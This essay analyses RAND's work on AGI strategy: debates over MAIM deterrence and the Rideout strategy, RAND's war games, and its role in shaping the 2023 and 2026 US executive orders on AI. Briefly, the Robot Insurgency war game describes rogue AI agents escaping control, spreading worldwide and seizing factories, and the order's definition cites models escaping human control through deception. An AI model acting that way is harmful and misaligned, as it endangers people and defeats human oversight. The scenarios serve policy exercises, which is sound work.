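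Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to critics that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, threats of sabotage are likely anyway, and the practical task is to make them less dangerous. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also treats the argument partly as a forecast of what great powers will do, which critics cannot refute by pointing out that such a world would be dangerous.

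Mazarr replies that governments do not yet behave this way. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, he writes, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a long competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment will look like a last chance to act. This is the main disagreement between the two sides. If he is right, the crisis MAIM is meant for will never come, but his confidence could do great harm if progress turns out to be sudden.

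### What a second strike would mean for AI

Mazarr also argues that MAIM gets Cold War deterrence backwards. Under MAD, neither superpower could gain by attacking first, because the other would still have enough weapons to retaliate (a secure second strike). MAIM instead relies on a standing threat to strike first.

Suppose a country has 1,000 nuclear missiles and its enemy can destroy 95 percent of them in a surprise attack. The remaining 50 could still wreck most of the enemy's large cities, so the attack would be madness. The enemy does not need an exact count, because the same would be true of 30 missiles or 80. But if it expected to destroy all but a few, it might be tempted to try. The threatened country would then be tempted to fire before it lost its missiles, and each side would have to worry that the other was reasoning the same way. Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases was about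 escaping the situation in which too few weapons would survive to deter an attack.

To deter an enemy, a weapon must be able to survive an attack, and the enemy must know it exists. Each side has to be able to judge roughly what the other would have left. Missile submarines meet both requirements, because an enemy can know that they exist and what they carry without knowing where they are.

| What made retaliation a source of stability | Nuclear forces | AI |
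|---|---|---|
| Something survives an attack | Submarines are hard to find, and silos are hard to destroy | Copies of a model are easy to keep, but large data centers are hard to hide |
| What survives can punish the attacker | A few dozen warheads would do enormous damage | A small remnant of computing power might do little |
| The attacker can estimate what would survive | Satellites can count silos and bombers | Outsiders can see buildings but not what a model can do |
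| The victim knows who attacked | A missile's path usually shows where it came from | A cyberattack may be hard to trace |
| The balance changes slowly | New missiles take years to build | A new model or training method can arrive without warning |

The ability to punish is the most important of these differences. Even a few nuclear weapons are useful for deterrence, whereas an AI industry is valuable largely in comparison with a rival's. A country left with a twentieth of its computing power after an attack has probably lost the AI race. Protecting data centers therefore reduces what an attacker can gain, but it doesn't add a threat of retaliation. Mazarr seems to recognise this, because he wants the United States to be able to retaliate "across a wide range of tools", which need not include AI.

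The United States and China also still have nuclear weapons, so bombing a data center in either country would mean attacking the homeland of a nuclear power, and the old reasons for caution would apply in full. The more serious danger is that AI might weaken those reasons. RAND's paper on relations with China describes a hypothetical missile defense good enough to cancel out a nuclear deterrent. If AI made that possible, second-strike stability would be a literal concern rather than an analogy, because a country could lose its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

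MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in the kind of act it tries to prevent. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and a government can refrain from one by doing nothing. AI research is under way in both countries, so a government can comply with MAIM only by slowing or changing what it is already doing. Schelling called threats meant to make an opponent act "compellence". He thought compellence was usually harder to achieve than deterrence because the opponent has to know how much it must do and has to back down publicly.

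### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller take a different lesson from the Cold War. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and then responding, instead of launching on the first warning. Their AGI Rideout strategy applies a similar idea to the whole transition to AGI. They think the danger comes from an all-out race in which governments expect the first country to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. As with Mitre's fifth problem, this expectation can do harm even if it is wrong.

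Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve less, and developing ways to counter an adversary's new military uses of AI. The first measure is meant to deter conflict and keep American progress going. The second is meant to keep a rival from thinking that a new AI-enabled weapon gave it an advantage it could exploit. According to an anonymous blog critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), they want a Strategic AI Response Agency to develop countermeasures quickly and a National Intelligence Center for AI to monitor what adversaries are building.

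The strategy treats winning the race as an unreliable route to safety, so it does not aim to win. According to the same critique, Frelinger and Mueller point out that a sprint pays off only if five things happen: the United States gets to AGI first, the benefits come quickly, those benefits last, rivals do nothing desperate in the meantime, and the disruption to society stays manageable. Even if each had an independent 80 percent chance, the chance of all five would be only about one in three.

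Frelinger and Mueller do not try to slow the race either, because they want to preserve American technological progress. They intend their measures to be useful whatever course AI takes and to leave future leaders as many choices as possible. The strategy is easier to adopt than a treaty because the United States can begin without China's agreement. But it offers little to people who think the main danger is AGI itself rather than a war over it, since defending a data center protects a misaligned system as well as a safe one.

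The critique's further objection is that an AGI, unlike a nuclear weapon, might improve itself. If each AGI quickly designed a better successor, a country could ride out the transition and find that it no longer mattered. This is a real weakness, though it applies to any strategy short of winning or stopping the race. Under Rideout, the United States can still try to stay ahead, and the strategy limits the damage if that attempt fails, at least if a rival's lead grows slowly enough for countermeasures to work.

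The blog's author also sees a contradiction in how Frelinger and Mueller treat intelligence. They reject MAIM partly because states cannot tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet they want an intelligence center to spot dangerous uses of AI early. But a false alarm would be more dangerous under MAIM, where it could start a war, than under Rideout, where it would waste money on a defense nobody needed. A missed warning would do harm under either strategy.

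The complaint that Beijing might misread American defenses is stronger. China could take the hardening of AI infrastructure as a sign that the United States was preparing to pull far ahead and expected a fight. Nuclear strategists faced the same problem. They found it reassuring when a country protected its missiles, because that reduced the need to fire them early, but more alarming when it protected its cities, because a country that could survive retaliation might be readier to attack. By that reasoning, hardened data centers should worry China less than defenses that would weaken a Chinese response. Frelinger and Mueller's countermeasures could be of either kind, depending on what they counter.

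### War games, then and now

Matheny told ChinaTalk that he once asked Andrew Marshall which of RAND's innovations in method had mattered most, and suggested deterrence theory, game theory and modelling. Marshall chose the war game instead, because it got decision-makers to realise that they had been relying on unrealistic assumptions. This is a second-hand report of one man's opinion, but Marshall had been both a RAND employee and a customer. Matheny says RAND still probably runs more classified war games than any other think tank.

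The center's AGI exercises demand much less of participants. They use RAND's older "Day After" format, in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours on an imaginary crisis and need no preparation. Participants usually play senior members of the National Security Council, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. After a briefing, they discuss what to recommend to the president. The facilitator then moves the story forward, generally making the crisis worse, and they have to decide again. RAND chose this format so it could repeat a scenario with many groups.

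*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. It opens after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible, and other countries report similar attacks. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and they do not communicate.

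The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They could hardly do both at once, so some looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

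The players also did not know which systems the government could shut down, or how. In all four runs they wanted to switch off the affected machines, but private companies owned most of what they needed to reach, and some of the robots might have come from abroad. When they tried to decide which infrastructure to unplug first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. By the second turn, they were asking for an analysis of the AI's psychology.

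The conflict between mobilising and cooperating is the sort of finding Marshall had in mind. People in a seminar can agree that attribution matters without noticing that their two favourite responses are incompatible. Other results follow more directly from the script. Players are bound to want a more resilient power grid after a scenario in which AI agents seize it. The scenario can't show how likely such an attack is, and Smith and his colleagues do not claim that it does.

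The choice of players also matters. RAND counted 17 current or former government officials among the 50 participants, and the rest were analysts. One run had 11 analysts and one official, while another had only officials. Marshall valued war games for their effect on the people who would make the decisions. A run full of analysts may produce good ideas, but it cannot change the assumptions of a cabinet secretary who did not take part.

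Nobody in Robot Insurgency played China or the AI. Their moves were scripted, so the exercise could not show how an opponent would respond to an American threat or reassurance, which is a serious limit for a center interested in deterrence. To test whether Rideout would calm Beijing or MAIM would provoke it, RAND would at least need a second team free to choose its own responses.

A scenario about a race to AGI came closer to the questions in the strategy papers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. Players first heard that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had passed a performance threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked the government for support. The players had to judge both technical claims under pressure, and many wanted the government to be better at judging such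 claims.

Players who believed that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even one that bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. This supports Frelinger and Mueller's claim that beliefs about the advantage can create danger. The evidence is limited because the players were advising an American president and had only two hours, but it is better than just asserting that leaders would behave this way.

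RAND says the center has run hundreds of these simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published set, ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident. Rich Girven, who worked on that set, links the exercises to cybernetics, the study of control through feedback founded by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, rather than to nuclear strategy. He argues that the games give policymakers feedback before a real crisis does.

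### Several doctrines under one roof

The center's papers do not form a single strategy. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) examines the incentives that each of Mitre and Predd's five problems would create for the two countries. It identifies reasons to cooperate on all five, and only reasons to cooperate on nonexperts with dangerous weapons and AI systems beyond human control, since neither government gains from a terrorist's pathogen or a runaway AI. The incentives are most mixed for wonder weapons. Both countries will race to build them, and the one that expects to lose may be tempted to strike first, but that risk also gives both a reason for restraint.

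The researchers suggest building on a November 2024 agreement in which the leaders of both countries accepted that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That promise was modest, and keeping it requires little sacrifice from either side. The researchers admit that agreements on advanced military AI would be extremely difficult, but their approach still depends on diplomacy in a way that Rideout does not.

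RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, published in March (RAND 2026), calls for resilience to be the central goal of public policy on AI. It defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and applies the idea to the economy and communities as well as national security. It objects to waiting to see what AI does, and argues that a similar failure to act on social media left society weaker. It draws its lessons from engineering, psychology and ecology.

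Mazarr's own proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines several of these ideas. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its AI industry and wider society harder to disrupt. Mazarr had ChatGPT write a summary of the strategy and quoted it with approval.

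Other RAND authors want the United States to compete differently. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that Washington is training for a sprint to AGI when it should prepare for a marathon in which countries compete to put AI to use. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) treats resilience as a way to compete, because a country that copes slightly better with AI accidents could build a decisive lead over time, whereas Frelinger and Mueller treat it mainly as a way to avoid disaster.

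These authors mostly dislike preventive attacks and betting everything on being first. They disagree about whether a sudden breakthrough is likely and how much to rely on China. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) aims to turn polarised arguments of this kind into concrete strategies. Because of these disagreements, RAND has no single view of AGI for an official to adopt. Strategists at the older RAND also disagreed, and Brodie and Kahn drew very different conclusions from the same weapons.

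### Whether the nuclear ideas do any work

A nuclear concept matters to the argument in one of these papers if the conclusion would change without it. The second strike meets this test in the debate over MAIM. MAD was stable because each superpower could retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM relies on threats to strike first. Without the concept of a second strike, a reader might conclude from MAD that mutual threats would also keep the peace over AI. The concept also helps distinguish defenses that reassure a rival from those that alarm it.

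It contributes less to the general idea of resilience. The March 2026 paper takes that idea from ecology and psychology, and power grid operators would probably recommend backup systems without having read Wohlstetter. In his testimony, Mitre uses the comparison with the nuclear arms race mostly to convey how serious the problem is, and his five problems do not depend on it.

Root's game theory analysis begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. This result depends entirely on the payoffs, since choosing a prisoner's dilemma means assuming payoffs that lead the players to betray each other. The model becomes more informative when Root adds repeated play, wonder weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike.

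The standard theory of repeated games shows why these additions matter. Let T be what a country gains by sabotaging a cooperative rival, R what each gets when both cooperate, and P what each gets when both sabotage. Suppose one betrayal ends cooperation for good, and let d be the weight a country gives to the next round compared with this one. Cooperation can then last if d is at least (T − R)/(T − P). If T, R and P are 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 0.5. If a wonder weapon raises T to 9, the threshold rises to 0.75. The weapon might also end the rivalry, which lowers d because there may be no next round in which to punish the betrayal.

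The formula shows why wonder weapons matter beyond their destructive power, and why Mazarr's belief in gradual progress makes him more hopeful about restraint. It doesn't provide a value for T. Another mathematical model published by RAND makes this uncertainty more explicit, since policymakers can use it to compare strategies under different views of the benefits and risks of accelerating. Officials can use such a model to see what their assumptions imply, but they still have to get those assumptions from somewhere else.

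The most direct inheritance from the Cold War in this work may be the question of what gives a country the advantage in a long rivalry, rather than anything to do with nuclear weapons. Marshall spent decades at the Office of Net Assessment asking that question about the Soviet Union, and his office paid for RAND's research on it. Mazarr built on that research to argue that the winners of the AI era will be the societies that adapt best, as Britain gained more from the Industrial Revolution than France did, despite France's excellent scientists. Matheny has called Mazarr's work on long rivalries as interesting as what Schelling did at RAND.

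## How RAND's advice reached the 2023 executive order

No government has publicly adopted any of the strategies in RAND's AGI papers. RAND's clearest effect on American AI policy came earlier, when its staff testified to Congress, circulated a proposal among congressional aides, and reportedly sent the White House draft text for an order on AI. President Biden signed that order on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it in full as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order is the best case for testing whether RAND's AI analysts changed a decision, as Wohlstetter did with the bomber bases.

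### RAND's advice in 2023

Matheny was talking to Congress about AI before Open Philanthropy made its first AI gift to RAND in April 2023. On 28 February, according to RAND, he briefed the House intelligence committee on the threats from AI and synthetic biology. On 8 March he gave a Senate committee eight recommendations in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny 2023). He suggested treating AI hardware as critical infrastructure and considering rules for tracking where it goes and how people use it. He also suggested considering a regulatory framework for AI. He did not specify a number of chips or an amount of computation for any of these measures.

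On 19 April 2023, Matheny appeared before a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny 2023), RAND's overview of that testimony, he says that what keeps him up at night is the use of AI to develop cyberweapons and bioweapons for which there are no reliable defenses. He thought such models would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American technology. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) reported little debate at the hearing about the danger, but some disagreement over who should write the rules and how urgently.

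Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had served in the Biden White House alongside Matheny, was working on the same problem less publicly. On the day of Matheny's testimony, he emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. He attached a detailed plan for licensing AI developers, which he said he had already shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he wanted Congress to pass licensing requirements that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. He told them the plan was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said he had wanted privacy because the document was not final.

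Forty congressional aides are a large audience for a document too unfinished to publish, even in Washington, where unfinished proposals circulate all the time. They presumably paid attention partly because its author was a senior scientist at RAND. A licensing plan from someone in that position carries some of RAND's authority even if he says it isn't RAND's. RAND formally reviews its publications, and this unpublished plan had not faced the public criticism that publication invites.

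In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny 2023), his testimony to the House Science Committee on 22 June, Matheny proposed that companies report large computing clusters (such as those with more than 1,000 AI chips), large training runs (more than 10^26 operations) and large trained models (more than 100 billion parameters). He wanted developers to assess the risks before training a model and to test it before release, with red teams acting as attackers. He also argued that safety would help American companies commercially, as it had helped the country's aircraft and drug makers, and that a major AI accident could set the industry back as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power.

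Politico later reported that Matheny had recommended licensing to this committee. His five written recommendations do not mention licensing, so he may have suggested it in answer to a question, or the reporter may have interpreted his call for mandatory reporting as a call for licensing.

Alstott testified on 19 September before a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists two other witnesses, including CSET's director, Dewey Murdick. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023) makes six recommendations. The boldest is that independent assessors should examine frontier models for threats to national security, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, and that unsafe models could be held back until the developer fixed them. This is close to licensing, though Alstott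 did not use the word. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

At a RAND staff meeting in October, days before Biden signed the order, Matheny acknowledged that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Politico made this public in mid-December in an investigation of RAND's role in the order.

### What section 4 of the order required

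The order covers much more than catastrophic risk, including jobs, civil rights, privacy and visas for skilled workers. The reports about RAND focus on Section 4, which deals with safety and security.

Its main subject is the "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

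Companies developing such a model, or planning to, had to keep the government informed about their training activities and how they protected them, who held the model's weights and how they guarded them, and how the model did in red-team tests. Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. But no company had to pass a test or get permission before releasing a model.

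Biden imposed these duties without a new law by using the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government direct industry towards military needs, and it also lets the government demand information from companies. Biden relied on separate emergency economic powers to cover foreign customers of American cloud companies. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring these companies to report any foreigner who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

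The definition is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows for certain what a model can do until somebody has trained it. The order therefore used the amount of computation as a substitute until Commerce wrote something better. The reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any computing cluster in a single data center with a fast network and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second.

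A cluster right at that limit would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the training threshold. Real machines spend much of their time waiting for data. If the cluster ran at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, the run would take about 29 days, a plausible length for a serious training run. The two thresholds are therefore fairly consistent, since a company with a reportable cluster could train a reportable model in about a month, while one with a much smaller cluster would need most of a year.

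For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. The same cluster would reach it in under 17 minutes. A cluster with a thousandth of its power, perhaps 100 top-end chips, would take the same 11.6 days, so this rule could apply to a university laboratory that otherwise had no reason to think about the order.

OpenAI has never published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, nor has xAI for Grok-3. The research group Epoch AI has estimated roughly 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, about a fifth of the threshold, and around 4 or 5 × 10^26 for Grok-3, at least four times the threshold. Alstott told senators that 10^26 was several times larger than any previous AI system, which agrees with the estimate for GPT-4. The general threshold was therefore set for the next generation of models and probably covered none that existed when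 Biden signed the order. The order was no longer in force when xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025.

### Alstott's recommendations and the order

In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Matheny asking about RAND's part in the order. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he claimed that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott had made a year earlier. The order and the recommendations are both public, so anyone can check his claim.

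| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 did | Adopted? | Earlier or parallel versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report large clusters, secure them, and identify anyone running a very large computation | Owners report clusters; Commerce proposes checks on foreign cloud customers | Partly | An order of January 2021 on foreign use of American cloud services |
| Make developers of models above 10^26 operations, and those running the hardware, keep them secure | Developers report how they protect training and weights | Reporting only | Companies' promises to the White House, July 2023 |
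| Independent assessment before and during training and before release, with unsafe models held back | Developers report red-team results; agencies write guidelines and build testing tools | Barely | Murdick on red teams; Altman and two senators on licensing |
| A safe harbor in which companies and agencies share safety problems | Nothing comparable | No | Companies' promises to share information, July 2023 |
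| Customer checks by sellers of synthetic genes and of the machines that make them | A screening framework that includes customer checks, compulsory only for buyers with federal research money | Partly | Existing federal guidance |
| Compulsory screening of synthetic genes above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework, with no length given | Partly | Existing federal guidance |

Section 4 touched on five of the six recommendations but adopted none in full, so Cruz's claim holds for those five only if "captures" means "touches on". Alstott wanted the government to require secure practices and independent review, but the order mostly required companies to describe what they were already doing. For synthetic genes, the order used the government's power as a buyer of research and otherwise encouraged companies to take part.

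Legal limits may explain this weakening better than anyone's opinion of Alstott's ideas does. He was advising Congress, which can create a licensing system. A president acting alone has to use powers that Congress has already granted, and the Defense Production Act is much better suited to collecting information than to holding back a product. Even so, the order did not contain the licensing that Alstott had been urging on congressional staff since the spring.

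The numbers are more revealing than the general subjects.

| | Matheny, June 2023 | Alstott, September 2023 | The order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Cluster | More than 1,000 AI chips | More than 10,000 advanced AI chips | At least 10^20 operations a second |
| Model size | More than 100 billion parameters | None given | At least tens of billions of parameters |
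| Biological models | None given | None given | More than 10^23 operations |

The training threshold matches exactly, but the cluster threshold is much higher. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs between 1 and 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the precisions commonly used for training, so the order's limit equals roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of them. That is at least five times Alstott's figure and 50 times Matheny's. Either RAND's drafters changed their minds after September, or somebody in the government thought their numbers would cover too many data centers.

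Section 4 also required much that neither man had asked for in these hearings, including a report on how banks should manage AI-related cyber risks, security reviews of government data that could help someone build weapons, and a public consultation on models whose weights anyone can download.

### What RAND contributed

Accounts of RAND's influence tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that RAND staff supplied draft text, that RAND came up with the provisions, and that its donor's priorities led to those provisions.

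There is good evidence that RAND helped draft the order. Cruz's letter relays Politico's finding that RAND staff, including its senior information scientist (Alstott's title), gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Matheny had told his staff that RAND helped. A RAND spokesman described the help more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes the spokesman as saying that RAND's job is to do research and share it with policymakers.

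The two descriptions may refer to the same documents. If a White House official asked for help, a RAND scientist sent several pages of proposed text, and government lawyers rewrote them, RAND could truthfully describe those pages as initial recommendations and a reporter as substantial drafts. Comparing the drafts with the final order would show how much of their wording survived, but neither RAND nor the White House has published them.

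Later accounts made RAND's role sound larger without adding evidence. DailyAI wrote that RAND's work extended to drafting the final documents. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* called the order "heavily shaped" by RAND. Both articles rely on the same Politico investigation.

RAND's account also shifted slightly. In 2025 a spokesperson told Fox News Digital that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, though RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*). This is compatible with what Matheny told his staff in October 2023 if he was describing his colleagues' work. But "no role" covers only the drafting. Matheny had given Congress the figure of 10^26 four months before it appeared in the order, and he ran the organisation whose staff were helping to write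 it.

That figure is also the best evidence that RAND originated something in the order. Matheny and Alstott had both recommended this threshold in public before their colleagues worked on section 4, which included the same number. The simplest explanation is that RAND introduced it, or at least argued for it, although specialists in AI policy were discussing computation thresholds throughout 2023 and several people could have thought of the same round number.

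For most of the other provisions, RAND was one of several sources. Red-teaming was a main recommendation of the June hearing, and Murdick stressed it, according to COSSA's *House Science Committee Holds Hearing on Advancing AI*. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, share information about risks and protect their weights. The rules on foreign cloud customers extend an order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, when Matheny was still at CSET. The 2023 order told officials to draw on existing government guidance for screening synthetic genes. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, and Paul Scharre of CNAS had all publicly proposed licensing.

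Some of these people shared a donor with RAND. Open Philanthropy had paid for Scharre's work and for almost everything at Murdick's CSET. Their support for similar ideas is evidence that RAND was not the sole inventor, but it also fits the view that one funder had helped several institutes towards the same conclusions.

The claim that the donor's priorities caused the provisions is much harder to establish. Critics can point out that Open Philanthropy made its first AI gift to RAND in April 2023, the month Alstott circulated his licensing plan, and that section 4 deals with the dangers that worry the donor most. RAND replied that the money did not affect its recommendations and that its rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

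Matheny's March testimony supports RAND here. He was already recommending that the government track AI hardware and consider regulation, so the April gift cannot have given him those ideas. But Open Philanthropy had been backing him since 2019, and the timing of one gift doesn't show what he would have thought, or what platform he would have had, without that earlier support.

Money can also influence policy without changing anyone's mind, by paying for staff time. A contract for a specified study would not normally cover the time spent drafting rules for a White House, but a discretionary gift could. RAND has not said who paid for the work on the order, so this remains a guess, but it is the most plausible way the donor could have affected the text.

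### Advice without a finished study

The officials who decided on the bomber bases had a completed study in front of them. In contrast, Alstott's testimony, part of the RAND advice behind the order, carries RAND's standard notice that it is not a research publication, and it cites only Matheny's earlier testimony. In June Matheny cited a Stanford index showing that the United States led in AI. Neither man explained in his written testimony why the threshold should be 10^26 operations rather than 10^25 or 10^27.

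RAND's final reports on its biology experiment and on model weights came out in 2024, after Biden had signed the order. Staff working on the order may well have known about early results from both, but outsiders could not yet use either final report to check the advice.

RAND's advice on biology did not closely match its research. Alstott told senators in September 2023 that existing models could help non-state groups conceive, design and carry out attacks that would cause pandemics. Four months later, Mouton and his colleagues reported that models from the summer of 2023 had given no measurable help in planning such attacks. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, but Alstott's would have alarmed a senator more, and it was the only one made before the order.

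There are reasons to be lenient about this. Officials wanted to act in 2023, and an adviser who waited for the final report might have missed the decision. A reporting requirement is also easier to justify on weak evidence, because its purpose is to produce better evidence. McNamara's recruits also influenced policy through daily work as well as studies, but as government officials. In 2023 Alstott and his colleagues worked for a private institution, and outsiders learned of their drafts from a reporter.

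### The provisions after January 2025

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. A RAND paper of April 2024, quoted in Cruz's letter, had warned that a new president could overturn the order and had recommended more permanent action by Congress.

Some of the order's contents outlived it. The 10^26 threshold reappeared in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, also survived, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. These evaluations depend on voluntary agreements with the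 companies. In substance, they are closer to Alstott's independent assessment than the order's reporting duties were, because the government does some of the testing itself.

The Trump administration returned to the subject in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. In May the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said the White House was considering an order that would require companies to prove future models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". That proposal was at least as ambitious as Alstott's comparison with rocket launches. An early unsigned draft would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

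The final version was much milder. Trump called off a signing in late May, saying he disliked parts of the text and feared it would hurt the United States in its competition with China. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that the technology industry had pressed him over the order and that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had objected in person. The order he signed on 2 June, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners receive them, down from 90 in the earlier draft. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could fit it into their normal preparations for a release.

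Trump's order also chooses models differently. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks instead of a computation threshold. This addresses a weakness of the 2023 threshold, which could cover a large harmless model and miss a small dangerous one, but outsiders cannot tell how capable a model must be for the order to cover it. The order does not mention synthetic genes, and it states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence.

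The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found some of its tasks similar to those in Biden's order, but described an apparent shift from making AI safe to protecting systems from attack. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Section 4 did not give officials that power, although Alstott had recommended in 2023 that dangerous models be held back.

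Officials had 60 days to work out the details. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that they had finished, and the leading companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting that month. The administration decided not to publish it. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national-security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Models with downloadable weights appear to be exempt, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

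CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework's text was still secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published in October, describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, had used the same phrase in August and predicted something more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's rules. If Conner and Thierer are right, the government has moved towards licensing under Trump, who revoked Biden's milder order and whose own order disclaims that aim. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026) reported that Trump and six companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September.

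None of these accounts connects RAND, CSET, CNAS or Horizon with the 2026 order or the framework. They describe the main influences as Mythos, the companies and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who led the work and met Anthropic's chief executive in April. RAND has offered to help, though. Its spokesperson told Fox News Digital in 2025 that much of its analysis addressed parts of Trump's AI plan, including evaluations and secure data centers, and that Matheny wanted to contribute to the administration's policies.

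The silence is only moderate evidence that RAND had no part. Politico's report on RAND's role in Biden's order came nearly seven weeks after the signing, even though the order was public. RAND also does classified work for the Pentagon, so if its analysts had helped the NSA design the test that decides which models the government reviews, outsiders might never find out.

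## Inquiries by Congress, dissent at RAND and the charge of donor influence

The public learned about RAND's part in the 2023 executive order from a reporter. Leaks are a haphazard way to oversee an institute that uses private money to advise the government, but more orderly checks would probably not have revealed RAND's role.

RAND says it has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, and it publishes a list of those whose commissioned projects were active in fiscal 2025 and came to at least $100,000. The list does not show which funder paid for which study. Its wording also fits a contract better than a gift that Matheny distributes himself, because the donor of such a gift has not commissioned a specific project. RAND's internal review covers its publications, which did not include Alstott's licensing plan or, presumably, the text that RAND staff sent to the White House. The remaining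 checks are Congress, reporters and employees who object.

### Objections inside RAND

Schreckinger (2023) interviewed Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter who had uncovered RAND's role in the order, for *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. Bordelon had obtained audio of a meeting at which employees voiced concern about RAND's AI work. Some worried that since taking Open Philanthropy's money, RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruist ideas into policy. Clients come to RAND for objective advice, so this suspicion could damage it even if all its studies were sound.

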